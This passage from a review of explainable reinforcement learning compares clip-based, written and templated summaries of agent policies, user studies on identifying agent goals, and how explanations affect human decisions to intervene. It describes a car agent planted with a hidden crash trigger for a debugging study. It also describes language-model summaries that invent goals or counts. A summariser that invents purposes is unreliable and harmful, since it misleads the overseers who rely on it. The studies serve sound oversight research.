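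A summary that worked for both kinds of viewer would remove the need to guess which kind a viewer is. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, looked for such summaries using simulated viewers. In Pac-Man and the HIV task, some summaries worked fairly well even for the kind of viewer they were not designed for, but none did on the coloured grid. There, a viewer who reasons about rewards can work out a path, whereas an imitator has to have seen something similar.

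### Showing the moments when a wrong action costs most

A program can also choose what to show without any model of the viewer. Saulières distinguishes summaries made of short sequences of behaviour from those made of *critical states*, single situations where the agent's choice matters a great deal. A later section covers whether critical states help people decide when to take control. A related kind of summary lists landmarks, the milestones an agent must pass to reach its goal.

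HIGHLIGHTS, the program that Septon and colleagues combined with reward bars, produces short films. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, defined the importance of a state s as the gap between its best and worst actions:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where the maximum and minimum are over all available actions. The program runs the agent many times, records the most important moments, and adds some of what happened before and after each one. The films in their experiments contained five scenes of 40 steps each. A variant compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the film and keeps the more important of the two. This prevents five nearly identical scenes from filling the film.

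An important moment may reveal little about the agent's trade-offs. Suppose the delivery bonus is 20 points and the mud penalty is 3. When the delivery robot chooses between the muddy route, worth 10 points, and the 8-step detour, worth 12, the importance is 2. If the detour takes 12 steps instead, it is worth 8 points, and the importance is still 2. At a fork with no mud, where one corridor leads to the door in 4 steps and the other takes 30, the importance is 26. HIGHLIGHTS would put that fork first, although the viewer would learn nothing about mud from it.

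Amir and Amir wanted to show how capable an agent is, and their experiments tested whether viewers could judge this rather than whether they understood the agent's reward. They trained three versions of a Pac-Man player for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and these averaged scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Participants watched films of two players at a time, chose one to play on their behalf, and earned a small bonus if they picked the better one.

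In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of choosing correctly were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first scenes of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random scenes. The first scenes were misleading because the best player took risks early and looked likely to lose. In the second experiment, with 48 people, the variant that avoids similar scenes further improved people's choices in the hardest comparison, between the two weakest players. People's confidence did not reliably indicate whether they had chosen correctly.

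Amir and Amir point out two weaknesses in the importance formula. If an agent has many possible actions, the worst may be so bad that no agent would consider it, and nearly every state will then look important. The formula also uses the agent's own Q-values, which may be wrong. If a badly trained car did not recognise a dangerous junction, the formula would give that junction low importance, and the film would leave out the scene viewers most needed to see.

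### Letting people ask for clips

A viewer who suspects something about an agent may want to see a kind of situation that the automatically selected clips don't include. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a system that lets people search a library of recorded behaviour. Users fill in menus to describe how a clip should begin and end and what should happen in between. For a simulated car, they might ask for clips that begin in lane 1 behind another vehicle and end in lane 4. The system turns the request into a formula in temporal logic, a language for describing the order of events, and finds matching clips.

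With the delivery robot, an operator could ask for every clip that begins beside mud and ends on the other side of it, then compare the detours the robot took with those it did not take. This would let the operator test their guess about the mud penalty without anyone having to predict what that guess is. But the system searches only what the agent has already done, so if no recorded layout had a 12-step detour, the operator could not find one. An expert also has to define the menu terms beforehand, and nobody can search for a feature the expert left out.

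Amitai and colleagues first checked whether people with no training in logic could use the system. After about ten minutes of instruction, forty people matched requests with clips or written descriptions. On four of the six questions, about 90% chose the right answer from four options, and on all six they did better than chance. Nearly all mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip. Participants found the system effective but were neutral about its efficiency, and several wanted fewer options.

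A second study tested whether the system helps people find a fault. The researchers programmed a car to drive normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another vehicle on the screen, after which it tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI looked for the trigger, 8 with ASQ-IT and 5 with HIGHLIGHTS. They first made a guess after seeing two clips of the fault, then used their system to check it. Answers scored from 0 to 3:

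| System | Average score before checking | Average score after checking | Exact trigger in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4 of 8 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 of 5 |

The students with HIGHLIGHTS began with better guesses, but three of the five replaced the correct trigger with a vaguer one because they could not find clips that tested it. One complained that even 100 more videos of the same behaviour would not have helped. The students with ASQ-IT could search for cases that might prove them wrong, and most revised their guesses. With so few participants, the scores are only suggestive. The study also doesn't show that non-experts would benefit, since all the students knew some AI and a researcher sat with them throughout.

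ASQ-IT is most useful to people who already have something to check. Amitai and colleagues suggest starting with a HIGHLIGHTS film for a general impression and then searching for particular behaviour. Combining demonstrations selected by a program with ones that people request themselves may also help them learn a policy. Lee and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Qian and Unhelkar in which people learned best from this combination.

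## Summarising an agent's goals in written language

Even when clips of an agent are well chosen, people who watch them still have to work out what the clips have in common. A written summary spares them this work. For example, someone can read that a delivery robot goes a long way round to avoid mud, instead of watching ten detours to notice the pattern. But the reader has to trust the summary's author, which in several recent systems is a large language model.

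### From episodes to a summary

SySLLM (short for synthesized summary using large language models) describes an agent's policy from records of its behaviour. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) tests it on agents in two kinds of simple game. In MiniGrid, an agent moves around small rooms and deals with objects such as keys, doors and lava. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, it gathers food and materials, makes tools and fights monsters.

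The method has four steps:

1. The trained agent plays several episodes, or complete runs. The researchers recorded 50 for each MiniGrid agent and 5 for each Crafter agent, whose episodes are much longer.
2. A program called a *captioner* turns every step into text. It uses fixed rules to describe what the agent can see, such as a locked door ahead and a key to the left, and to name the action the agent takes. The record also includes the agent's total reward so far.
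3. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, reads the record and writes a summary. If the record is too long to read at once, the model summarises each part separately and then summarises those summaries. In Crafter, each part was one episode.
4. The model writes ten versions. SySLLM turns each into an embedding, calculates the average embedding, and keeps the version that is fifth closest to it. The closest versions tend to be too general, and the furthest include too many details from particular episodes.

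The captions limit what a summary can explain, because the language model has no evidence of anything they leave out. The list of features limits IRL in the same way.

*From Actions to Words*, an earlier version by Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2025), includes the full prompts. The prompt for Unlock, a MiniGrid game in which the agent has to open a locked door, includes questions about recurring patterns, efficiency, how much the agent's actions vary and how far it can see, along with a request for a summary that non-technical readers can follow. It also gives the model the goal, which is to earn as much reward as possible by opening the door.

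SySLLM therefore describes behaviour and does not infer a reward function. In Unlock, the agent's purpose comes from the prompt. The summaries also contain no weights, so readers learn little from them about trade-offs. For example, "The robot avoids mud" would be true whether the delivery robot's mud penalty was 3 or 5.

### What the summaries contain

In another MiniGrid game, the agent has to open a red door and then a blue one. SySLLM generated the summary "The agent prioritizes opening the red door before the blue door, optimizing reward accumulation." Anyone could check the record for the order in which the agent opened the doors, but its purpose is harder to check. If the red door was always on the left, an agent that had learned to open the left-hand door first would have received the same description.

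Two of the three agents in Unlock had learned to open the door in as few steps as possible. The "goal-directed" agent had a wide view and succeeded in 93% of episodes, while the "short-sighted" agent saw only a 3-by-3 area and succeeded in 77%. The third agent acted at random and almost never succeeded. According to the summaries, the goal-directed agent turns towards the nearest key or door, the short-sighted one follows the right-hand wall, and the random one has no clear strategy.

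The full summary of the goal-directed agent wrongly refers to 70 episodes, when the researchers recorded 50. The model may have taken the number from the prompt, which gives 70 as the maximum number of steps in an episode.

According to the same summary, the agent can't see far and might do better with a wider view. This is defensible, because the agent could not see behind itself. But the summary of the short-sighted agent contains almost the same point, so a reader comparing the two would not learn that one agent sees much further than the other. The prompt may have encouraged this by suggesting that the agent might see only part of the grid.

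### How far experts agreed

Six graduate students who had trained such agents checked SySLLM's summaries of eight agents, with three students per agent. They watched about two minutes of video of each agent and wrote their own summaries, following much the same instructions as the language model. On average, SySLLM's summaries covered 84% of the students' points, with a partial match counting as half. The students then judged the points in SySLLM's summaries that they had not made themselves. By the same scoring, they supported 84% of all SySLLM's points. For one agent, all three students rejected SySLLM's claim that the agent often looked for walls around it.

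A two-minute video can't show that an agent behaves consistently over 50 episodes. It is also easier to accept a plausible statement than to come up with it. The students' instructions for Unlock also stated the goal, so their agreement about the agent's purpose doesn't show that anyone could have worked it out from the behaviour.

### Preferences and accuracy in the user study

Admoni and colleagues then compared the written summaries with films made by HIGHLIGHTS, the program that selects moments when a wrong action would lose the agent the most reward. They analysed results from 192 people recruited online, who first learned the rules of Unlock and passed a quiz. Each person watched a two-minute video of one of the two trained agents, then rated a written summary and a HIGHLIGHTS film of that agent. The written summaries scored higher on all eight ratings, including clarity, completeness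 and usefulness, and 75.5% of people thought they were better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour.

In a second task, participants saw summaries of the three agents either as text or as films, and matched each summary to one of three 20-second videos. Both groups did better than guessing, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any agent. The direction of the difference also varied, with odds ratios of 0.58 for the goal-directed agent, 0.76 for the random one and 1.39 for the short-sighted one. For the short-sighted agent, readers were significantly more confident than viewers, but not significantly more accurate.

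The matching task also didn't test whether people understood the agents' goals. The two trained agents had the same goal and the random one had none, so participants could match them by looking for skilful or aimless movement.

Some participants seem to have read too much into the text. One wrote that the summary explained why the agent turned at apparently random corners. Another believed it revealed the agent's code, including a strategy of always turning right at a wall. The agent was a neural network that contained no such instruction, and the strategy was only a pattern generated by a language model that seemed to fit the record.

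### When a summary invents a purpose

Language models learn from text written by people, and in that text someone who walks up to a key usually wants to open something. This helps the models write sensible summaries of agents that pursue ordinary goals in ordinary ways, but it can make their summaries wrong when an agent's goal or behaviour is unusual.

A written summary can attribute goals to an agent that has none. SySLLM's summary of a random agent in Crafter criticises the agent's poor survival strategy, its failure to defend itself and its inability to learn from past failures, but the agent had no strategy and was not trying to survive. A reader might expect it to fight back if it had a better sword, when it would still choose actions at random. The summary made this mistake even though the prompt asked whether the agent's actions looked purposeful or random and told the language model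 not to speculate about reasons.

The experts supported 93% of the points in this summary, the highest figure for any of the eight agents. Most of the points describe real events, since the agent did lose health and repeatedly fail to make tools. But the summary wrongly describes these events as failed attempts to do something, and a check of individual points can easily miss that error.

The same mistake could do more harm with a capable agent that has learned the wrong goal. Suppose a prompt told the language model that the CoinRun agent's goal was to collect coins. If the agent ran past relocated coins, the model might describe it as a careless coin collector. A supervisor might then conclude that the agent needed more practice, when it had actually learned to go right and was already good at it. Even if the prompt didn't state a goal, the model might assume that the agent was trying to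 collect coins.

Admoni and colleagues consider invented content rare in their summaries. They guard against it with an instruction to describe only observable patterns, the selection of a typical version from ten, and a check by experts. Choosing a typical version can exclude a strange claim that appears only once, but not an assumption that all ten versions share. They suggest attaching video evidence to each claim in future. This would help readers check what the agent did, but not why. In *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, Admoni (2026) acknowledges that the more abstract and fluent a summary is, the harder it is to tell whether it is faithful to the agent's behaviour.

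### Fixed wording for teams of agents

One way to prevent invented motives in a summary is to fill in fixed sentence templates instead of using a language model. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) does this for teams of agents that each follow their own policy and see only their immediate surroundings.

The program first extracts the order in which each agent completed its tasks, then combines these sequences into one diagram. In an invented example, robot 1 clears an obstacle, robot 2 puts out a fire, and the two then rescue a victim together. The diagram has arrows from the obstacle and the fire to the rescue, but none between the obstacle and the fire, because neither robot's record shows which came first. Boggess and colleagues proved that the diagram always includes all of each agent's tasks and preserves their order.

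Twenty people recruited through university mailing lists tested the summaries. They saw a table of which robots did which tasks, with written rules about the order, for the three most common plans in 100 runs. For comparison, they also saw a separate flowchart for each robot, made with a method designed for single agents. They answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the summaries and 3.1 with the flowcharts, a significant difference. Response times were similar.

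People's opinions of the two formats differed much less. The new summaries scored significantly higher for completeness (p ≤ 0.04), but not for understanding, satisfaction, detail, usefulness for action, reliability or trustworthiness. With seven ratings, one p-value that low could easily be due to chance.

The program also answers questions about when agents do a task, why they don't do it under certain conditions, and what they do next. To answer a "when" question, it finds the shortest set of conditions that distinguishes the points where the agents completed the task from other points in the runs. It uses "must" for conditions that clearly came first and "may" where the order is unknown. For example, it might answer that task A must be complete before robots 2 and 4 can do task C, and that task B may need to be complete too.

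In a second study, 21 people answered all three types of question more accurately with these explanations than with ones that left out the uncertain conditions. They also rated these explanations higher on all seven measures. However, some questions were easy to answer from the text. For example, one asked which tasks could happen after a robot checked the stairs, and the explanation listed them.

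Fixed templates have weaknesses too. In a simulated warehouse with 4 robots and 19 tasks, an explanation contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones, which would not help an operator. The word "must" can also be too strong, because it is based on what happened in the simulated runs. If the robots always cleared an obstacle first because it was nearer, the program could present this as a requirement. Like SySLLM, the program describes behaviour without inferring a reward function, so it can't explain what the team would give up to finish a task sooner.

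### Testing each claim on the agent

Numbers in a summary are easy to check. A program that counted the episodes in the record would have caught the error about the 70 episodes. A claim about an agent's purpose needs the same kind of test as an inferred reward, in a situation where rival goals would lead to different behaviour. To test the claim that the goal-directed agent turns towards the nearest key, researchers could put two keys at different distances and see which one it approaches.

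*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FAX that automates this kind of check. A language model drafts an explanation and splits it into separate claims. It then tests doubtful claims by changing the situation and rerunning the agent's policy. Suppose the draft claims that a Crafter agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron. FAX can remove the iron from the scene. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, FAX deletes or rewrites the claim. If the test is inconclusive, FAX leaves the claim out or marks it as uncertain.

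The researchers trained three Crafter agents with different rewards: one favoured diamonds, one favoured collecting many items, and one lost points for attacking monsters. They then asked 41 questions about the agents' behaviour. To score each answer, they had another language model use it to make five predictions about what the agent would do in altered situations, then ran the agent to see how many were right.

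| Method | Correct predictions | Fluency (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Dashboard of explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model asked to reflect on its draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Fluency therefore did not indicate accuracy, and asking the model to reconsider its answer did not adequately replace running the agent. The score of 0.46 does not mean that 46% of FAX's statements were true, because each explanation led to different predictions, some easier than others. The scoring also favours FAX because it relies on the same kind of altered situation that FAX uses to check its drafts. No people took part, and the tests covered single decisions, so a claim about an agent's overall goal would require testing many more decisions.

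A language model also has to understand an environment before it can explain an agent that acts in it. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) tested this understanding in three open-weight models, using seven small environments where a program could calculate the right answers exactly. The questions included which action was best and which of two situations was safer, and the tests favoured difficult cases. A reasoning model answered 85% correctly and a mid-size model 70%, while a model with one billion parameters did worse than guessing. The questions were about the environment and the best way to act in it, so a high score doesn't show that a model can identify an agent's goal.

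Engineers who have inferred a reward function could write the summary from its weights instead of asking a language model to guess the agent's purpose. For the delivery robot with a mud penalty of 3, they could write, "The robot will take up to five extra steps to avoid two muddy cells." The sentence would be wrong if the inferred penalty was wrong, but an operator could check it by watching which detours the robot takes.

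## Testing whether people can tell what an agent is trying to achieve

People who have watched videos of an agent, studied bar charts of its rewards or read a summary of its behaviour may still be wrong about its goal. Researchers test their understanding by asking them to predict the agent's next action, identify its goal, or rate how well they understand the agent. People can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so the meaning of a claim that an explanation "helped people understand" depends on which test was used.

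### Predicting actions, identifying goals and rating understanding

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, compare next-action prediction with *goal identification*, in which people pick the agent's goal from a list. Next-action predictions are easy to score because researchers only have to run the agent. But people can often guess the answer, and in a task with thousands of steps, one step reveals little about the agent's goal. Goal identification requires several agents, each trained on a different reward function, so that researchers know the right answer for each.

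People can predict an agent's actions without knowing its goal. Someone who watched the CoinRun agent in its training levels could correctly predict that it would keep going right while wrongly believing that it was after the coin. If two goals lead to the same move in 9 situations out of 10, a person who has the wrong one in mind will still predict 90% of the moves. People can also predict an action by recalling what the agent did in a similar situation. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* sorted 363 explanations that learners wrote while studying a robot. Some learners referred back to earlier demonstrations, while others reasoned about features, costs and trade-offs. Those who reasoned this second way tended to learn the robot's policy better.

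People can also know an agent's goal and still mispredict its actions. A supervisor may know that the delivery robot delivers parcels and that mud lowers its reward, but not whether it will take an 8-step detour around it. In Anderson and colleagues' strategy game, people who saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent best but made the worst predictions at three decision points.

People who better understand an agent's strategy may not be better at choosing between agents. In *GANterfactual-RL*, participants studied three Pacman agents, one trained to hunt blue ghosts, one to eat power pills and one to avoid ghosts, and picked the objects that mattered most to each. People who saw altered images of the game, which showed what would have changed the agent's move, averaged 1.65 points out of 3, compared with 0.8 for people who saw only the original scenes. All participants then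 chose which of two agents should play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer, but the altered images made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that people didn't know the game well enough. An aggressive player can score more by eating ghosts, but many people assume that whoever survives longer will score more.

Ratings are the easiest measure to collect because researchers only need a questionnaire. Gyevnar and Towers argue that ratings measure people's opinions of an explanation, not whether they can use it. They still recommend collecting ratings, because a person who is wrong and confident may be worse off than one who had no explanation. Some papers, such as *RACCER* (2023), separately measure action prediction, understanding of an agent's preferences, and satisfaction. Others rely on ratings. *CausalXRL* (2026) reports an average rating of 4.63 for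 whether its explanations helped people understand the agents, and interprets this and similar ratings as a sign that people found the explanations highly effective.

### Four goals in Ms. Pacman

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, published in October 2025, Mark Towers and colleagues tested goal identification with the video game Ms. Pacman. They trained one agent on each of four reward functions:

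| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each energy pill and each blue ghost |
| Survive | +0.5 for each time step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each time step alive |

They included the last goal because people who debug agents also need to recognise behaviour that no sensible player would choose.

The researchers took 20 moments from the agents' games and explained each moment four times, once for each agent. Every screen therefore appeared with all four goals, so nobody could do better than 25% on average by looking at the screen alone. They tested four kinds of explanation:

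- *Videos of similar situations* showed what the agent did after a similar moment in its training.
- *Expected-reward summaries* used text and a chart to show the rewards the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps.
- *Next-action descriptions* stated the agent's next move in words.
- *Saliency maps* highlighted the parts of the screen that most influenced the next move.

The participants were 100 people from Britain and North America, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each saw all four kinds of explanation in random order and answered four questions about each kind. For every question, they picked one of the four goals and rated their confidence.

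| Explanation | Average accuracy | People with at least 3 of 4 right |
|---|---|---|
| Videos of similar situations | 53.0% | 44 |
| Expected-reward summaries | 34.9% | 9 |
| Next-action descriptions | 28.7% | 8 |
| Saliency maps | 22.5% | 5 |
| Expected from guessing | 25% | About 5 |

The two explanations that covered the agent's future did better than the two that covered only its next move. But the videos were the closest thing to watching the agent play, so people may simply have recognised its behaviour. Towers and colleagues did not test ordinary recordings of the agents, so we can't tell whether picking clips that resembled the moment in question helped.

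### Which goals people confused

With the videos, people correctly identified the agent that ate energy pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time, but the one that ate dots only 40.5% of the time. They mistook the dot-eating agent for the pill-and-ghost agent slightly more often than they identified it correctly, perhaps because an agent that clears a maze of dots also eats the pills in its path. When the agent was trying to lose a life, 45 answers were right, 21 were "survive" and 28 were "eat energy pills and ghosts", possibly because an agent that runs at a ghost to be caught can look like it is hunting the ghost.

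The expected-reward summaries worked well for only one goal. People identified "lose a life" 50.5% of the time and the other three goals about 30% of the time on average. "Lose a life" was the only goal with negative rewards, so anyone who saw a minus sign could pick it without understanding what the agent was doing. To tell the other three apart, people had to match the size and timing of the rewards to a goal, for example by noticing that survival earns a steady half point per step while dots earn whole points at intervals.

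Many people seem to have missed even the minus sign. Someone who noticed it every time and guessed among the other three goals would have scored 50% overall, well above the actual 34.9%. The researchers could have removed this clue by giving the agent a positive reward for losing a life, since discounting would still have encouraged it to lose one quickly.

With next-action descriptions, people identified the survival agent 46.5% of the time, but much of that score came from a preference for the answer "survive", which they also chose for about a third of the questions about the other agents. Towers and colleagues suspect that people would rather believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots than trying to die.

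With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. For the agent trying to lose a life, people answered "eat dots" 37 times and gave no other answer more than 25 times. A saliency map can show that a ghost matters to an agent, but not whether the agent is chasing it, fleeing from it or trying to be caught. People apparently relied on their own ideas about why an object would matter.

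### Confidence and accuracy

People were often confident in wrong answers. In the table below, "confident" includes "very confident", and the last two columns show average ratings out of 5.

| Explanation | Confident answers | Accuracy when confident | Ease of identifying the goal | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 68% | 57% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Next-action descriptions | 55% | 28% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
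| Saliency maps | 47% | 24% | 2.72 | 3.23 |
| Expected-reward summaries | 45% | 37% | 2.61 | 3.01 |

Across the study, people were confident about 859 of their 1,600 answers. They got 38% of those right, compared with 31% of the rest, so confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. It was most informative for the videos, where accuracy rose from 31% for unconfident answers to 60% for very confident ones, excluding five answers marked very unconfident. For next-action descriptions, only 21% of very confident answers were right.

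The ratings were also misleading. People felt they understood the next-action descriptions almost as well as the videos, but they were right little more than half as often with the descriptions. They rated the expected-reward summaries lowest for ease and understanding, but these produced the second-highest accuracy. A designer who relied on the ratings would have correctly picked the videos as the best explanation but put the other three in the wrong order.

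The total time a person took correlated only weakly with their accuracy (0.325). For next-action descriptions, correct answers took longer than wrong ones (p = 0.029), perhaps because people were imagining how the move could serve each goal, but the other three comparisons of this kind showed no difference.

Ratings and performance rose together for Boggess and colleagues' explanations of robot teams, but not for the reward bars that Septon and colleagues tested, so researchers have to measure both.

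### The Georgia Tech study

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared ratings with performance in a larger study. They gave 286 people 14 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question and was wrong on five. Seven groups each saw one kind of explanation, such as a decision tree, a few similar cases, or a table showing how probable each answer was, and an eighth group saw none.

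Afterwards, participants completed a 30-item questionnaire, scored from 30 to 210, about how well they understood the agent and could use its explanations. People who gave higher scores also trusted the agent more (r = 0.56) but were only slightly more accurate (r = 0.15, or about 2% of the variation in accuracy).

The type of explanation affected the ratings but had no significant effect on accuracy. Sentences about what would have to change for another answer to be right were rated 177 on average, and tables of probabilities were rated 145. The results don't support Silva and colleagues' conclusion that explainability improves performance. People who were good at the questions may simply have found the agent easier to follow.

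The group that saw no explanations gave an average score of 158, well above the scale's midpoint of 120 and higher than the score for tables of probabilities. The questionnaire must therefore measure something besides the quality of explanations, such as how sensible the agent's suggestions seemed.

These results support the Ms. Pacman finding that ratings are a poor substitute for testing what people can do, but they are only indirect evidence about goals. The agent in the Georgia Tech study answered common-sense questions and had not learned a policy by reinforcement learning. The researchers also wrote its explanations by hand, so participants never saw the output of a real explanation method.

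### Weaknesses of the Ms. Pacman study

A closed list of goals makes the test easier, because people can rule out options, as they could in SySLLM's matching task. It also prevents them from reporting a goal that the researchers didn't think of. Anderson and colleagues avoided this by having people describe the agent in their own words. Scoring such answers takes judgement, but two researchers who independently coded a fifth of them agreed more than 80% of the time. Researchers could instead add "none of these" to the list and include an agent for which that is the right answer, which would take less work.

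The researchers in the Ms. Pacman study marked an answer correct only if it matched the goal they had trained the agent on, though they acknowledge that the agents sometimes pursued these goals poorly. Suppose the agent trained to lose a life had learned to hide in a corner. A participant who answered "survive" would have described its behaviour correctly but been marked wrong. Basing the right answers on each agent's actual behaviour, as Septon and colleagues did for Pacman, would reduce this risk.

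The study also used a single, well-known game. Most people already have an idea of what Ms. Pacman should do, which may have influenced their guesses. They might have fewer expectations of a warehouse robot. None of the goals involved a trade-off, such as taking extra steps to avoid mud, so even a perfect score would not have shown that people understood how an agent weighs one thing against another.

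Results from language models suggest that low scores are not limited to the game. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) describes a program that compares a model's answers at successive points in its training and approximates the training reward as a weighted list of objectives in plain English, such as longer answers. In one test, people had to pick which of four objectives a set of sample answers illustrated. They were right 39.9% of the time when the program had chosen the samples and 25.5% of the time when the samples were random.

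Participants in the Ms. Pacman study had little time to learn, with a median of about 14 minutes for the whole survey, including instructions and 16 goal questions. An operator who worked with an agent every day might learn to read a saliency map or a reward chart much better. Each participant was paid £5 and had less reason to concentrate than someone responsible for a real machine. The researchers tested whether people understood the instructions but did not check later whether they were paying attention, and several participants reported that the survey or the explanations had confused them. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect poor instructions or haste. The researchers would now improve the descriptions, add attention checks and ask more questions about each explanation.

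### Adding an inferred reward without giving away the answer

None of the four explanations stated an inferred reward, so the study can't show whether stating one would help. Adding one to the same test wouldn't answer that question either, because anyone who read "+1 for each dot" could match it with "eat dots" without learning anything about the agent. Gyevnar and Towers make the same point about any explanation that includes the full goal.

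Disguising the names would not solve the problem. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) used language models as stand-ins for people. The models had to predict how a classifier would label short texts, such as biographies of surgeons and dentists, after the researchers had replaced the labels with codes such as "Class 0". The highest-scoring explanation only linked each code to its real label and contained no information about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues warn that synonyms would also give the labels away, so calling the dots in Ms. Pacman "small objects" would not be enough.

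A better test could have participants read an inferred reward, watch four short clips that start from the same screen, one by each agent, and pick the clip that fits the reward. They would have to work out what the reward implies for behaviour. The clips should start where the goals lead to different moves, for example with a ghost between Ms. Pacman and the last few dots. They should include moments when an agent does something odd, because otherwise people could score well by picking whatever a sensible player would do. Participants who had seen videos as their explanation could match those videos to the test clips, so the two sets would have to show clearly different situations.

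The agents could also differ only in their reward weights. For example, all four could earn 1 point per dot but have different penalties for losing a life (2, 10, 50 or 200 points). All four descriptions would then mention the same features, and people would have to judge how much risk each agent would take for a few more dots. The researchers would first have to check that the four agents behave differently.

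It is also possible to measure how much an explanation gives away. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, did this for written explanations of a language model's answers. If an observer could predict the answer from the explanation alone, without seeing the question, they counted the explanation as leaking. They then calculated

gain = share correct with the explanation − share correct without it

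separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and took the average of the two gains. In an invented example, 80 of 100 explanations leak. The gain is 70 percentage points for those and 10 points for the other 20. The overall gain is 58 points, but the adjusted figure is 40. The 10-point gain is the most useful figure here, because it shows how much people learned when they couldn't read off the answer. Leaking is a problem for the test and not necessarily for the explanation, since a supervisor may be glad to be told an agent's goal outright.

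The new study would need comparison groups. One group could see only the name of the goal, to test whether the weights help. Another could see the training reward, so that researchers could measure how much worse people do because of errors in the inferred reward. A third could see a deliberately wrong inferred reward along with a few clips of the agent, to test whether people notice the mismatch.

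## Testing whether explanations lead people to intervene correctly

Someone who has correctly identified an agent's goal may still stop it when it wasn't about to make a mistake, or trust it in a situation it can't handle. The EU's AI Act will require some overseers to be able to decide when to intervene, but only a few researchers have tested whether explanations improve these decisions. Others have tested related decisions, such as how to correct a robot's reward or whether to heed a robot's warning.

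### Hits, misses and needless interventions

Stepping in is correct if the agent would otherwise have made a mistake, and holding back is correct if it would not. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Agent would have erred | Agent would have coped |
|---|---|---|
| Person steps in | Hit | Needless intervention |
| Person holds back | Miss | Correct restraint |

A hypothetical example shows why researchers need all four counts. People supervise an agent for 100 episodes and should take over in 20 of them. They lose 10 points for each miss and 1 point for each needless intervention.

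| | Hits | Misses | Needless interventions | Correct restraint | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 12 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 76% | 96 |
| Explanation | 18 | 2 | 40 | 40 | 58% | 60 |

The explanation prevents 6 misses but adds 24 needless interventions. This lowers accuracy by 18 percentage points but cuts the total penalty by more than a third. The explanation is worth having whenever the penalty for a miss is more than 4 times the penalty for a needless intervention. Without the explanation, people incur a larger total penalty than the 80 they would have incurred by stopping the agent every time.

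People with the explanation may have caught more mistakes partly because they stopped the agent more often. Suppose the people without an explanation had also stopped the agent at random in 37.5% of the episodes they let run. They would have made the same 40 needless interventions as the people with the explanation but caught only 15 of the 20 mistakes, at a total cost of 90. The explanation therefore also helped people choose which episodes to stop.

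The person's own skill matters too. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, describe a person who can take control for a fixed number of steps and pays a cost c each time. For a single decision, taking over is worthwhile if

return with the person in control − c > return with the agent in control

Suppose the delivery robot is about to take the muddy route, worth 10 points, and its operator could steer it along the dry route, worth 12. The operator should take over only if doing so subtracts less than 2 points. Menkes and colleagues also point out that the person and the agent may each act well under a different reward function. An operator who hates cleaning muddy wheels might take over from a robot that is doing exactly what its engineers wanted, and whether that was needless depends on whose reward function is used to judge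 it.

People who take over from an agent do not always choose a better action. In an experiment in *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience in remote robot control supervised a simulated robot during its training, over about 2,000 runs. They tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, judged by the Q-values of a fully trained policy. A stalled robot is also easy to notice. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin never stalled, so a supervisor who waited for it to get stuck would have missed the mistake.

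### Showing people an agent's critical states

A *critical state* is a situation in which it matters a great deal which action the agent takes. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed showing people what an agent does in the states that it treats as critical. They count a state s as critical if

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

where t is a threshold that the engineers choose. HIGHLIGHTS, by contrast, compares the best action with the worst. Suppose three of an agent's four actions are worth 12 points and the fourth is worth −28. HIGHLIGHTS gives the state an importance of 40, and it gives the same score to a state in which one action is worth 12 and the other three −28. Huang and colleagues' formula gives the first state 10 and the second 30, so it picks out the state where the agent has only one good choice.

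The critical states are meant to help people decide when to take control. A person who has seen them can sort any new situation into one of three cases:

- The person doesn't think the situation is critical, so they can leave the agent alone.
- The person thinks it is critical, and the agent did the right thing in a similar critical state, so they can trust it.
- The person thinks it is critical, but nothing like it was among the agent's critical states, so they should take over.

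The third case requires people to notice that something is missing. For example, a passenger would have to realise that none of the pictures showed a pedestrian crossing the road where there was no crosswalk. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this puts a considerable mental burden on the person, who also has to know the task well.

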